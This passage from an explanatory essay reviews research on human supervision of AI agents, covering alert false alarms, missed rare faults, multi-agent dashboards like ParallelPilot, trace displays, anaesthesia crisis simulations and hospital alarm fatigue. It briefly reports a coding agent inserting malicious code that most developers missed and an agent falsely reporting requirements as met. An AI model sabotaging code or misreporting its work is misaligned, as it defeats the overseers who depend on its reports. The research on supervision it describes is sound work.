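On a standard measure of how well people tell failures from normal readings, the unaided students scored 3.0. Students whose alert missed failures scored 2.6, which was not significantly lower. Students whose alert gave false alarms scored 2.0, which was significantly lower, even though their alert caught every failure. They also did worse with the joystick than students with the perfect alert, even in trials where nothing was wrong and the alert stayed silent. They had no reason to watch the gauge when the alert was silent, because it never missed a failure, but they seem to have stopped trusting it altogether.

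For someone supervising agents, this suggests that a monitoring program with a low alert threshold can make people doubt its alerts and draw their attention away from agents that have no alerts. The size of the harm probably depends on details such as how often alarms are false and how often failures occur. In the students' task, 44 per cent of alarms were false and a failure occurred in half of all trials, far more often than people would tolerate in a working system.

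### When errors become rare

The rarity of errors is a separate problem. The psychologist Jeremy Wolfe found that people searching for a target miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. This effect depends on how often targets appear, unlike the vigilance decrement, which develops over time. A person who has looked many times and found nothing has correctly learned that the next search will probably find nothing either, and may stop looking sooner.

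The effect matters more as agents improve. Suppose a reviewer misses 10 per cent of faults when one output in ten is faulty, and 30 per cent when one in a hundred is. In 1,000 outputs, the poorer agents produce 100 faults, of which the reviewer misses 10, and the better agents produce 10, of which the reviewer misses 3. The better agents produce a tenth as many faults, but the number missed falls only to about a third. If the manager then decides that the better agents need less supervision and gives the reviewer 4,000 of their outputs to check in the same period, the reviewer misses 12 faults, more than with the poorer agents, even if working faster doesn't raise the miss rate.

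The percentages in this example are invented, and reading an agent's plan or code differs from scanning a display for an object. Experiments on AI agents could measure how strong the effect is for this kind of work, but their designers have usually made faults common because a session of about an hour would otherwise produce too few to analyze.

### Developers who run several agents

For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 developers and researchers at Microsoft in June 2026 who regularly ran several coding agents at once. The interviewees estimated that they spent 45 per cent of their coding time this way, nearly as much as with a single agent, and only 6 per cent without AI. Most ran two to four sessions at a time, and eight of the 14 most often ran three. Nobody had directly supervised more than eight, although one person sent small, isolated jobs to 20 sessions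 in the cloud. The numbers supervised directly are well below the eleven or twenty agents that the simple fan-out formula gave in the earlier examples. Agents that ask questions every few minutes would explain part of the gap. One developer with five or six running was almost always answering questions or redirecting an agent.

Most of the 14 developers began running agents in parallel to fill the time spent waiting for one to finish, and all of them found that supervising the agents was work in itself. Ten arranged their windows so they could see every session at a glance. Five of these ten split their main screen between the sessions, which left each window too small to show much detail. The remaining four of the 14 gave each agent a full screen and had to switch between them. In both arrangements, developers often missed something when they looked away. They wanted to notice when an agent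 had finished, had a question, had hit an error or was taking unusually long. Questions and errors needed the quickest response, but developers missed them most consistently. They would return to a session and find that it had been waiting for an answer. One developer could not remember what they had asked an agent in another window to do.

These accounts closely match the waits that Cummings and Mitchell measured with drones, where unnoticed problems caused far more delay than queues did. But the 14 people were enthusiasts from one research organisation, half of them doctoral interns, and nobody checked how often they actually missed a signal.

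In August, Long and colleagues tested ParallelPilot, a tool for supervising several AI agents. Before work starts, it identifies which jobs would change the same file or depend on one another, and suggests which agent should do each job and in what order. While the agents work, it keeps a log for each and shows their states on a dashboard, where an agent that needs an answer blinks yellow. Sixteen developers each worked on one small program with the tool and another without it, with the order balanced across developers. They had 20 minutes per program to complete six tickets, each a written request for a change.

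| Average per participant | Without ParallelPilot | With ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets completed, out of 6 | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Tickets completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Most agents running at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Noticed when agents finished or needed them (1 to 7) | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Felt in control (1 to 7) | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| Succeeded in redirecting agents (1 to 7) | 3.94 | 4.13 |

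Throughput rose by 63 per cent. The first four differences are statistically significant, but those in control and redirection are not. The true gain in throughput may have been larger, because 14 people finished all six tickets with the tool and might have finished more if there had been more to do. Six of the eight who used the tool first also said they applied what they learned from it when they later worked without it.

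The 63 per cent figure counts finished tickets, whether or not the work was correct. Participants did not have to review the code, and the researchers checked only that each ticket reported as complete matched a real change. If the same share of faulty work gets through at the higher speed, faults also enter the program 63 per cent faster. Four participants found the agents' output easier to verify with ParallelPilot, three found it easier without, and nine saw no difference.

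Several participants explained why a better overview had not given them more control. Without the dashboard, they had to work out what each agent was doing every time they switched windows, which was tedious but helped them maintain a mental picture of the work. Once the dashboard removed that need, one participant described "giving up my internal representation" of the work, and another tended to keep moving forward without inspecting anything deeply. In Endsley's terms, the dashboard improved perception but may have left comprehension unchanged or lowered it.

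Long and colleagues also did not set the number of agents. Participants chose how many to run, with advice from the tool, so the extra agent, like the extra tickets, was a result of the tool. The test therefore cannot show whether people supervised each agent less well because they had three instead of two.

### Checking a single agent's work

Experiments with one agent at a time give a better idea of how many faults people miss. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) asked 36 people who knew at least basic Python to complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In another two, it contained a fault that made an automatic check fail, with a comment that pointed to the problem. In the remaining two, it contained a silent defect, which broke a stated requirement but passed the check. The instructions explained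 that the check covered only basic functions.

Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39 per cent. The share ranged from 8 to 75 per cent across tasks, so the average depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. Confidence barely varied, and participants rated theirs at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where a defect remained. After three tasks, the researchers showed participants how their solutions had done. In the next three tasks, the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28 to 51 per cent, while their average confidence hardly changed, from 4.17 to 4.09.

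Laziness does not explain the misses very well, because in 65 of the 71 cases the participant did at least one check beyond the compulsory one. In 23 of these, it was a general check, such as running the supplied example again or asking the agent to look over its own code. One task asked for a running total of a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds. Running the supplied example might not reveal that, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. In 40 cases participants tested something specific to the task, and 35 of those tests produced evidence of the defect. In five of those 35 cases participants overlooked the evidence, and in four they recognised the defect but did not manage to fix it.

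Finding the right test takes time and knowledge. People averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes where they did not. Some of the extra five minutes must have gone on the repair, so the difference overstates the extra time a good check takes. But these participants supervised only one agent and had no queue. At the online shop, five more minutes on each of the ten requests would have added 50 minutes of work for Ruth and Tomasz at a very bad time.

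The six people who rated themselves beginners in Python resolved 17 per cent of the silent defects, compared with 39 per cent for the 23 intermediate programmers and 57 per cent for the seven advanced ones. Experience of using AI agents made no detectable difference. The groups were small and people rated their own skill, but the pattern supports the worry that practice at delegating to agents cannot replace experience of doing the work.

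Dissanayake and colleagues also found that participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came in the task right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. This would fit the rare-target effect, since a single success may be enough to make people expect another. However, the second group had only six people, the tasks differed in difficulty, and participants resolved silent defects no more often overall after a visible failure than before it. The researchers call the finding suggestive, which seems right.

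Deliberate sabotage may be even harder to catch. Long and colleagues cite an experiment with more than 100 developers in which 94 per cent failed to notice that a coding agent had inserted malicious code. When a monitoring program displayed explicit warnings, 56 per cent still accepted the code.

### What the supervisor sees

If people miss errors because an agent's record is too long to read, a better display should help. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) examined this in three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent, Magentic-UI, carries out tasks in a web browser and leaves a trace, which is a record of its plan, actions and reasons, with screenshots.

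In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once using the existing display. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, and ten of the twelve completed attempts gave a wrong answer. Most often, this was because the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it. Only half of the participants affected noticed the estimate, and none of them worked out the right answer. Another participant saw that the agent had strayed from the official website, remarked that this defeated the point, and decided to trust it anyway. People found the trace long and repetitive, particularly when they returned to a task after a break from it.

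The researchers then tried three summaries of finished tasks. A flowchart showed the agent's steps, a short text linked its statements to screenshots, and a checklist showed which requirements the answer met and what the agent had assumed. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognised this 39 per cent of the time with the flowchart, 52 per cent with the linked text and 65 per cent with the checklist. The comparison is loose because the tasks differed between the summaries. People with the checklist also took about a third longer overall. Perhaps more informatively, people who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. An agent can make a mistake in carrying out a sensible plan, and a summary of the plan tends to hide the mistake.

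For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built the checklist into the full trace, linked each requirement to the evidence, and compared this display with the ordinary one. Each participant judged four answers with each display, two of them wrong. Accuracy was 73 per cent with the ordinary display and 77 per cent with the new one, a difference of two judgements out of 48. People who correctly spotted an error took 230 seconds on average with the new display, compared with 271 with the ordinary one. But those who wrongly accepted an answer were more confident in it with the new display (4.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.6).

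The green tick marks may be to blame. The researchers prepared the checklist by hand from the agent's own account, so the display showed a tick even when the agent wrongly reported meeting a requirement. An automatic summary would do much the same, and the false ticks resemble the wrong advice in Skitka's flight simulator. With 12 people, all these estimates are rough, and the gain in speed could be due to chance.

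The new trace display and ParallelPilot seem to have had a similar effect. Both helped people work faster, but there was no clear evidence that either improved their judgement. This is a problem for anyone who uses such tools to justify assigning more agents to each person, because a display that shortens interaction time raises the calculated fan-out whether or not people notice as much in the shorter time.

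### The missing experiment

As of early December 2026, no published experiment appears to have varied the number of AI agents one person supervises and measured how many errors that person misses. Long and colleagues counted agents but not errors, while Dissanayake and colleagues counted errors with only one agent per person. In the first of the trace studies, everyone ran the same three tasks at the same time, so the number of tasks did not vary.

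Military testers have the same gap. Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 documented practices for testing systems and identified eight assumptions that AI agents undermine, including that a person can supervise the system. They assessed methods for repairing the other seven but left supervision as a priority for later research, partly because it requires experiments on people, which their collection of practices did not include. They add that nobody can judge whether an operator relies too much on a system without knowing how well it performs, and an agent that accumulates memory may perform differently from week to week.

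Researchers could run the experiment by assigning people at random to supervise one, three, six or twelve agents, planting known faults in the agents' work, and counting how many each group missed. They could make requests arrive evenly for some people and in bursts for others, to separate the effect of span from that of a shared cause. The experiment would need many more faults than the existing studies had. Dissanayake and colleagues, for example, had 71 silent defects altogether. If people catch 40 per cent of faults with one agent and 30 per cent with six, researchers would need about 350 faults at each span to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. They would need more in practice, because faults that the same person reviews are not independent.

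### Short tasks and low stakes

The short length of these experiments matters most for the study of cascades. In the joystick task, the gauge reset itself every 30 seconds, so a student who missed a failure started the next trial no worse off. In *Looks Fine to Me*, an overlooked silent defect did not affect the next task either. One ParallelPilot ticket depended on another, but 20 minutes left little time for a fault to create extra work later. The experiments therefore test separate links in a cascade, such as whether load lowers performance or false alarms weaken trust, and could hardly have shown one lapse causing the next. An hour in a laboratory also cannot show whether people lose skill over a year of approving requests.

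Small samples make the negative results uncertain as well as the positive ones. ParallelPilot's users rated their control 0.38 points higher on a seven-point scale, but with 16 people that difference could be a real improvement or chance. Most volunteers in these experiments were students or employees of technology companies, and Long and colleagues recruited theirs from their own company.

The lack of real consequences could push results in either direction. One participant in *Looks Fine to Me* said that the tasks felt low-stakes and that they would have checked more in serious work. Another became more careful after the results of the first round made them suspect a trap, which few supervisors at work would have reason to expect from researchers. Faults were also far more common than they should be at work. The agent's first attempt was wrong in two thirds of the tasks in that experiment,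 and half the answers were wrong in the final trace study. If people miss a larger share of faults when faults are rarer, such experiments overestimate how well people would catch them at work.

Finally, nearly all participants worked alone. Robotics researchers, among them Lewis, Wang and colleagues, have tested pairs of operators who either share a pool of robots or divide it between them. A team like Ruth and Tomasz faces the same choice. If they share the pool, whoever is free can take the next request, but each may assume that the other is watching a particular agent. Dividing the pool makes it clear who is responsible for each agent, but one person can have ten requests waiting while the other has none. The experiments on AI agents did not compare the two arrangements. They also gave participants no colleague to call, so they could not measure how long an overloaded supervisor waits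 before asking for help.

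## Simulator studies of anaesthesia crises

Since the late 1980s, researchers have staged emergencies in realistic operating rooms, where doctors treat a computer-controlled mannequin and their actions make the emergency better or worse. Unlike in the experiments with AI agents, one mistake can make the next task harder, and participants can call a colleague.

An anaesthetist's ordinary work resembles supervising agents. A machine breathes for the patient while the anaesthetist watches the monitors and makes small adjustments. *Nontechnical Skills and Crisis Resource Management in the Operating Room* (Gandotra and Santos, 2024) repeats a common description of the job as "hours of boredom interspersed with moments of terror". The first signs of trouble can be ambiguous. In one scenario in *Assessment of Clinical Performance During Simulated Crises* (Gaba, Howard and colleagues, 1998), nothing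 happens for five minutes. The patient's blood pressure and heart rate then rise in response to the surgery, while the heart trace begins to show that the heart is short of oxygen. An anaesthetist could reasonably attribute all of this to the surgery, but the patient is heading for cardiac arrest.

The main difference from supervising many agents is that each of these doctors has only one patient. The simulator studies can therefore show how people handle a fast, confusing failure, but not how supervising many things at once affects them. Hospital records of anaesthetists covering several rooms are more useful for that.

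### From noticing a problem to correcting it

Gaba and DeAnda (1989), in *The response of anesthesia trainees to simulated critical incidents*, staged five problems for 19 trainees and timed how long they took to notice each one and start correcting it. Times varied widely between trainees. On average, they noticed a cardiac arrest after 7 seconds and a disconnected breathing circuit after 21. When the breathing tube had gone too far down and reached only one lung, they took 105 seconds to notice a problem and 555 to start correcting it. They took 111 seconds to notice an abnormal heart rhythm with low blood pressure and 365 to start treating it.

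Noticing a problem quickly did not guarantee a good response. Trainees spotted the cardiac arrests almost at once but made major errors in 58 per cent of them, so a louder alarm would hardly have helped. It might have helped with a kinked drip line, which trainees took about four minutes to notice but then corrected quickly. A dashboard that blinks when an agent needs an answer helps with problems like the drip line. Ruth's slowness to find the common cause at the online shop was more like the misplaced tube.

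DeAnda and Gaba (1991), in *Role of experience in the response to simulated critical incidents*, gave the same problems to eight experienced anaesthetists, who tended to react faster than the trainees but still made errors. They were not significantly faster than second-year trainees, but with only eight of them, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

The doctors also ran into problems that nobody had staged. DeAnda and Gaba (1990), in *Unplanned incidents during comprehensive anesthesia simulation*, counted 132 of these incidents in 19 sessions, or about seven per session. Of these, 87 were human errors and four were equipment failures. Most of the incidents did not develop into anything serious, and 96 were simple. A cascade could start this way, with a doctor who is busy with one problem causing another, but the count cannot show whether one incident made the next more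 likely.

### Fixation errors

Another 27 of the 132 incidents were fixation errors, in which a person keeps to a first diagnosis or plan despite new evidence against it. Fixation was even more common in *Anesthesiologists' management of simulated critical incidents* (1992). Thirty anaesthetists, 20 of them fully trained, treated simulated patients on a computer screen, and 63 per cent made at least one fixation error or failed to revise a plan that no longer fitted. This does not conflict with the 27 in 132, which is a share of incidents rather than of people. Only 40 per cent of the anaesthetists recognised a severe allergic reaction, and those who gathered more information were more likely to do so.

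*On Reducing Fixation Errors* (Ortega and Nasrullah, 2019) describes three forms of fixation error. In one, called "this and only this", people consider only one explanation. In the paper's example, a healthy middle-aged man's lungs were difficult to ventilate after a doctor inserted a breathing tube through his nose. The team was convinced that his airways had tightened and never considered that the tube might have kinked. He died from lack of oxygen.

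In an "everything but this" error, people consider various explanations but not the right one. In one case, an eight-year-old boy's heart stopped after staff gave him a liquid feed with ten times the prescribed amount of potassium. The resuscitation team did not consider excess potassium, and he died.

In an "everything is okay" error, people do not accept that there is a problem, perhaps because they assume a monitor is giving a false reading. Ortega and Nasrullah advise doctors to treat a false reading as the last explanation to consider. The advice is sound when alarms are usually right, but it would take up too much of a supervisor's time if the monitoring program gave mostly false alarms, because each one would require a full investigation.

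Ruth made a "this and only this" error. The broken database explained nearly all the skipped tests, so she assumed it explained the refund test too. Her first diagnosis was correct, which probably made the exception harder to notice. When failures share a cause, a supervisor may take too long to find it and may then blame it for unrelated failures.

Overload may encourage fixation. In *Fixation bias in healthcare* (2023), the French health authority, HAS, lists heavy workload and fatigue among the contributing factors and adds that stress, alarms and noise reinforce fixation once it has begun. This is plausible, but the simulator studies described here did not vary workload to test it. A misleading handover also does not always delay diagnosis. In *The impact of the framing effect on performance*, a 2025 randomised trial using a simulated emergency, doctors whose handover was worded to steer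 them away from the right diagnosis took no longer to reach it than doctors who received a neutral handover.

Reports of real incidents suggest that many go wrong before anyone settles on a diagnosis. Schulz, Krautheim and colleagues (2016), in *Situation awareness errors in anesthesia and critical care*, reviewed 200 reports from a German database and classified the errors by Endsley's three levels of situation awareness. They found errors of perception in 38 per cent of cases, comprehension in 31.5 per cent and projection in 12 per cent. People choose which incidents to report, and reviewers know that each ended badly, so the total of 81.5 per cent is not a rate for anaesthesia in general.

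### Four responses to a blocked breathing tube

Jenny Rudolph, who modelled the tipping point with Repenning, wanted to know why some doctors escape fixation. In her simulated case, an anaesthetist takes over the care of a 29-year-old woman who urgently needs her appendix removed. The patient's oxygen level soon falls because too little air is reaching her lungs. An asthma attack, a collapsed lung or too little muscle relaxant could explain this, but some evidence contradicts each explanation. The real cause is mucus partly blocking the breathing tube.

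Thirty-nine advanced trainees faced this case, and Rudolph recorded their actions and what they said about their diagnoses. *The Dynamics of Diagnosing* (Morrison, Rudolph and Carroll, 2008) reports four patterns of response.

| Pattern | Doctors | Diagnoses considered, on average | Different treatment steps for a diagnosis, on average | Times they considered their favourite diagnosis, on average | Doctors who solved the problem |
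|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stalled | 2 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 0 |
| Fixated | 11 | 3.8 | 2.0 | 10.0 | 0 |
| Vagabonding | 17 | 6.1 | 1.5 | 5.4 | 0 |
| Adaptive | 9 | 5.0 | 3.6 | 5.9 | 7 |

Stalled doctors could hardly think of a diagnosis and so did very little. Fixated doctors quickly settled on a plausible but wrong one. In *Modeling the Dynamics of Time-pressured Diagnostic Sensemaking*, Morrison, Rudolph and Carroll (2007) explain that most fixated doctors kept repeating the same treatment and came to read the results as support for their diagnosis.

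None of the vagabonding doctors solved the problem, even though they considered the most diagnoses and earlier researchers had generally recommended considering more possibilities to cure fixation. These doctors jumped from one diagnosis to another without doing enough to rule any out. Adaptive doctors considered slightly fewer diagnoses but pursued them further. Similarly, a supervisor at the online shop who restarts one agent, glances at the network and then opens a log may seem open-minded but learn very little.

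Morrison and colleagues built a mathematical model of these patterns. In the model, treatment steps produce evidence that makes the doctor's leading diagnosis seem more or less plausible. As the diagnosis seems more plausible, the doctor gives less weight to new evidence, so a wrong diagnosis can become steadily more convincing. This feedback can also be useful, because steps take time and a doctor who abandons each diagnosis at the first doubt never finishes testing one. *The dynamics of action-oriented problem solving*, the 2009 version, therefore concludes that confirmation bias, usually considered a fault, helps people solve this kind of problem.

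Seven of the nine adaptive doctors succeeded and none of the other thirty did, but this difference partly follows from how Rudolph defined the groups. She derived the patterns from the same sessions, and working through several treatment steps both qualified a doctor as adaptive and was a likely way to find the mucus. All 39 doctors also faced the same case, which had only one right answer. A stronger test would sort doctors by their behaviour in one crisis and see whether the pattern predicted their success in a different one.

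In her thesis, *Into the big muddy and out again*, Rudolph (2003) attributed the failures to limits in reflection and communication, not to a lack of technical knowledge. The trainees had learned about blocked tubes, but recognising one under pressure may itself be a technical skill, and the study cannot easily separate that skill from reflection.

### Crew training for anaesthetists

Airlines and air forces had already developed cockpit (later crew) resource management, a form of training for crews whose members were individually competent but worked badly together in an emergency. David Gaba, Steven Howard and colleagues at Stanford University and the veterans' hospital in Palo Alto adapted it as anaesthesia crisis resource management, with grants from the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation (APSF). Gaba (1995) recounts in *Simulator Training in Anesthesia Growing Rapidly* that they wrote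 the curriculum in 1989 and 1990 and held the first two courses in autumn 1990. Participants attended short lectures, then spent several hours in simulated crises. After each crisis they watched a video of themselves and discussed what they had done.

LITFL's *Crisis Resource Management (CRM)*, a page on a medical education site, lists 15 principles that Gaba later published with Marcus Rall. Five of them address failures that also occurred at the online shop.

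The rule to **call for help early** means calling before being sure that help is needed, and accepting that some calls will be unnecessary. A helper who arrives late, as the senior colleague at the online shop did, has less time to change the outcome.

**A team should have a clear leader.** Gandotra and Santos explain that the leader usually remains "hands-free", leaving practical tasks to others in order to keep track of the whole situation. A doctor who is struggling to insert a tube can easily miss a falling blood pressure.

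The leader gives each person tasks that suit their abilities. Otherwise, two people may do the same job while an urgent one waits, or the most capable person may end up with all the work.

The rule "re-evaluate repeatedly" is meant to counter fixation by having people ask at intervals whether the first diagnosis still fits. Rudolph's vagabonding doctors show that the rule can fail if people change diagnoses before testing any of them.

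Stress makes even familiar steps harder to remember, so a team should read them from a card or have someone read them aloud.

Unbound Medicine's *Safety in Anesthesia* gives a shorter version, "Name/Claim/Aim". Someone names the problem aloud, even if only to say that the cause is unknown. Someone then claims the lead and aims the team at a short list of actions and questions. At five past two, Ruth could have said that ten agents had stopped and she did not know why. That might have prompted a search for a common cause before the engineers answered any requests.

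A hands-free leader in a team of two leaves only one person to answer requests. If ten requests take five minutes each, Ruth and Tomasz can clear them in 25 minutes, while Tomasz alone needs 50. The team still gains a great deal if Ruth stops answering requests, finds the broken database within five minutes and pauses all the agents. But if the requests have nothing in common, she has doubled the time needed to clear them. The rule therefore suits bursts of similar requests better than a steady overload, and it is easier to follow if a third person can be called.

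### When doctors call for help, and what help does

Between 2012 and 2014, eight American simulation centres recorded 263 fully trained anaesthetists in 284 staged emergencies, each lasting about 20 minutes. A second anaesthetist waited in another room, unable to see what was happening. This helper could enter after nine minutes if called, and entered after twelve in any case. The first anaesthetist called for help before the twelve-minute mark in 93 per cent of the emergencies.

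So these doctors did not usually struggle alone to the end, as Ruth and Tomasz nearly did. But we can learn little about delay from the 93 per cent figure, because it includes both doctors who called at the first sign of trouble and those who called after eleven minutes. The setting also made calling easy, because the doctors were on a course about emergencies, expected something to go wrong and knew that a colleague was available. Many doctors in private practice told the organisers that they could rarely get such help at work.

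Expert raters judged the first anaesthetist's performance satisfactory in 70 per cent of the emergencies. When it was unsatisfactory, the joint performance of the first anaesthetist and the doctor who came to help was satisfactory in 34 per cent of cases. A satisfactory individual performance became an unsatisfactory team performance in only one emergency. The helper therefore seldom made matters worse, despite arriving in the middle of a crisis. This is encouraging for teams that call for help late, although most of the unsatisfactory performances remained unsatisfactory after help arrived.

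Doctors who called for help also generally performed better. This is weak evidence that calling improved their performance, because good judgement could explain both, and there were only about 20 emergencies in which the first anaesthetist did not call. Gandotra and Santos describe an early call as the most important determinant of the patient's outcome, but the simulations do not support so strong a claim. To test it, researchers would have to send help at random times and compare how the simulated patients fared.

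### Crisis checklists

Of the five rules, using written aids has the best experimental support. *Simulation-Based Trial of Surgical-Crisis Checklists* (Arriaga, Bader and colleagues, 2013) studied 17 operating-room teams from one academic medical centre and two community hospitals. The teams went through 106 simulated crises, such as cardiac arrest and massive bleeding. Each team handled a randomly chosen half of its crises with a set of checklists and the other half from memory.

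Teams missed 6 per cent of the critical steps with the checklists and 23 per cent without them. The Becker's ASC article *Surgical Checklists Improve Safety in OR Crises* reports this as a 74 per cent lower chance of missing a step. Each team worked under both conditions, so differences in skill between teams cannot explain the result.

The trial shows that people under pressure forget things they know and that a written list can remind them. It is less informative about diagnosis, because the score counted recommended steps for recognised emergencies, and a team has to know roughly what is wrong before it can choose the right list. Rudolph's trainees faced an emergency without a clear name. A list for that situation would need to start with the symptom, such as poor airflow, and go through the possible causes in order, which would also stop a vagabonding doctor from skipping steps.

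A list for agent supervisors could start from a symptom too. If three or more agents stop within five minutes, the supervisor might first pause the rest, then check the services the agents share, then call a colleague. But somebody has to foresee the type of failure before they can write a list for it. A list about shared services would have shortened the queue at the online shop, but it might not have drawn attention to the one test that had failed for a different reason.

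Having checklists available during an exercise also does not mean that staff will use them at work. *Use of Cognitive Aids*, a survey of anaesthesia staff in France and Canada, started from the observation that English-language publications had promoted such aids for two decades, but nobody knew how familiar French staff were with them or how widely they used them.

### Does the training carry over to real patients?

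The first evidence for crisis training was participants' opinions of it. Howard, Gaba and colleagues (1992) report in *Anesthesia crisis resource management training* that participants in the first two courses found them intense, helpful and highly enjoyable. Scores on a written test rose significantly among trainees in the first course but not among experienced anaesthetists in the second. In Boston, 262 doctors took the course in its first year. Months later, high percentages of them said that it had made them better leaders and more effective at asking for help. They may have been right, but people are poor judges of how much a demanding course has changed them when they enjoyed it.

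Training changes what people do in simulators. In one comparison of teaching methods for cardiac arrest, all 26 people who trained in a simulator assigned tasks to others, compared with 7 of the 26 who had lectures. Twenty of the simulator group asked colleagues for suggestions, compared with five of the lecture group. The course teaches these behaviours, and the study measured them in the kind of setting where people had practised them, so the result shows that people learned them but not that they would use them on an ordinary working day.

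Evidence about real patients is much thinner. In 2010, *Simulation-based education for building clinical teams*, a review, found scant evidence that crisis resource management training in healthcare works. Studies had measured participants' reactions and knowledge but not changes in behaviour at work or in patients' health. Gandotra and Santos (2024) are more confident. They note that better teamwork goes with fewer complications and bloodstream infections, and that teamwork and performance are related in much the same way in simulators and in real operating rooms. This makes it plausible that skills learned in simulators transfer to real operations, but well-run hospitals may have both better teamwork and healthier patients even if the training caused neither. APSF (2023) still noted a lack of objective evidence for several methods of countering cognitive bias in anaesthesia.

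The main obstacle to showing that simulator training benefits patients is that real crises are rare. *AI-driven virtual standardized patients combined with scenario-based simulation in anesthesiology training*, a pilot trial from 2026, justifies simulators partly because real crises are unpredictable and teachers cannot reproduce them at will. Researchers face the same problem. Suppose that 20 per cent of crises end in serious harm and that training reduces this to 15 per cent. Detecting the difference with 80 per cent probability would take about 900 crises among trained anaesthetists and 900 among untrained ones. If each anaesthetist had one crisis a year, researchers would have to follow 1,800 anaesthetists for a year. Evidence of benefit to patients is therefore likely to be weak whether or not the training works, so its weakness should count only slightly against the training.

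There are some signs that the skills fade. In the 1992 screen-based study, only 30 per cent of the anaesthetists managed a cardiac arrest according to the guidelines, and the time since their last course in advanced life support was an important predictor of who did. In the 284 staged emergencies, about two thirds of the doctors had been in a simulator before, and they performed no better than the rest. However, the researchers asked only whether a doctor had previous experience, so a single afternoon years earlier counted the same as regular practice. By 1995, Stanford required its trainees to repeat the crisis course every year. This seems a sensible precaution, but these studies do not establish how often people need to practise.

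Teams that supervise AI agents could test transfer more easily than hospitals can. A company could disable a test database in a copy of its system, without affecting customers, and record how long the supervisors took to find the common cause and call a colleague. It could do this without warning on an ordinary working day, when supervisors were using their normal tools and working with their normal colleagues. The company could also measure how quickly the skills fade by repeating the exercise after three, six and twelve months, with different supervisors each time so that none had practised in an earlier drill.

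## Observation of nurses and alarms in hospital wards

Hospital nurses often watch several patients at once through monitors, which track each patient's heart rhythm, breathing and oxygen level. A monitor sounds an alarm when a reading crosses a limit, much as a monitoring program alerts a supervisor when an agent behaves unusually. Unlike doctors in a simulator, nurses hear these alarms all day, and nearly all of the alarms turn out to be unimportant. Researchers have counted the alarms, filmed nurses' responses and surveyed nurses. The main dispute is whether nurses who respond slowly have stopped noticing alarms or have learned which ones can wait.

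### A month of alarms in intensive care

Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded all 2,558,760 monitor alarms for 461 adults in five intensive care units in San Francisco during March 2013. Most appeared only as text on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound, or 187 per occupied bed per day. A nurse with two such patients would hear an alarm from one of them about every four minutes, as well as alarms from neighbouring beds. Seventeen patients had a cardiac or respiratory arrest that month, or one for about every 22,000 audible alarms. That ratio exaggerates the waste, because alarms also warn of less serious problems that staff can treat.

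Four nurse scientists checked 12,671 alarms for six heart rhythm disturbances against the stored traces and judged 88.8 per cent of them false. One patient, whose heart signal was weak in most of the traces, produced 5,725 of the alarms. Even if all of that patient's alarms were false, about 80 per cent of the other patients' alarms would still be false.

Many of the true alarms did not call for treatment either. Drew and colleagues counted 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast and potentially fatal heart rhythm, after excluding one patient whose implanted device stopped each episode. Only 12 of the remaining episodes lasted the 30 seconds at which guidelines recommend treatment.

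### Why monitors give so many alarms

A monitor also can't simply wait to see whether a problem passes, because all 12 of those episodes were life-threatening, and five of the six patients who had them died. Waiting 30 seconds would have delayed help every time. Drew and colleagues preferred a ten-second delay, which would have removed 85 per cent of the true alarms for this rhythm.

A missed emergency can kill a patient, while a false alarm takes a few seconds of a nurse's time, so it makes sense to make each alarm sensitive. But hundreds of such decisions together cause trouble. The monitors in San Francisco do seem to have caught emergencies well, since several alarms preceded each of the 17 arrests.

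Some alarms remain in use after the original reason for them is gone. Extra heartbeats set off the most common type, about 855,000 times in the month. When hospital monitoring began in the late 1960s, doctors believed that these beats led to fatal rhythms and gave patients drugs to suppress them. A trial published in 1989 found that more patients died on the drugs than on a placebo. Monitors still reported the beats 24 years later, although this hospital had silenced the alarm. A company that adds an alert after every incident with its agents could accumulate outdated alerts in the same way unless someone is responsible for removing them.

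Other alarms came from settings that did not suit the patient. One patient had a persistently irregular heartbeat at 130 to 135 beats a minute, and the hospital's standard upper limit was 130. Nobody raised the limit or turned off the repeated warnings about the rhythm, and the monitor gave an average of 211 alarms an hour for six days.

### Two video studies with different results

Christopher Bonafide, a doctor at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, and his colleagues put cameras in patients' rooms because counting alarms doesn't show what nurses do about them. For *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time* (Bonafide, Lin and colleagues, 2015), they filmed 36 nurses and 40 children for 210 hours, with half of the children in intensive care and half on a general ward. They recorded 5,070 alarms, of which 2,445 concerned the child's condition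 rather than, for example, a loose sensor lead. Of the alarms about the child's condition, 87.1 per cent in intensive care and 99.0 per cent on the ward were nonactionable, meaning that they did not lead to treatment or a consultation at the bedside, and reviewers judged that they should not have.

The researchers then timed how long the nurse took to enter or look in after a potentially critical alarm sounded with no clinician in the room. They compared these times with the number of nonactionable alarms from the same child in the previous two hours.

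| Nonactionable alarms in previous two hours | Alarms timed | Half answered within (minutes) | Three quarters answered within (minutes) | Response time estimated by statistical model (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care, 0–29 | 70 | 1.6 | 8.0 | 2.8 |
| Intensive care, 30–79 | 122 | 6.3 | 17.8 | 5.3 |
| Intensive care, 80 or more | 27 | 16.0 | 28.4 | 8.5 |
| Ward, 0–29 | 159 | 9.8 | 17.8 | 7.7 |
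| Ward, 30–79 | 211 | 11.6 | 22.4 | 11.5 |
| Ward, 80 or more | 58 | 8.3 | 57.6 | 15.6 |

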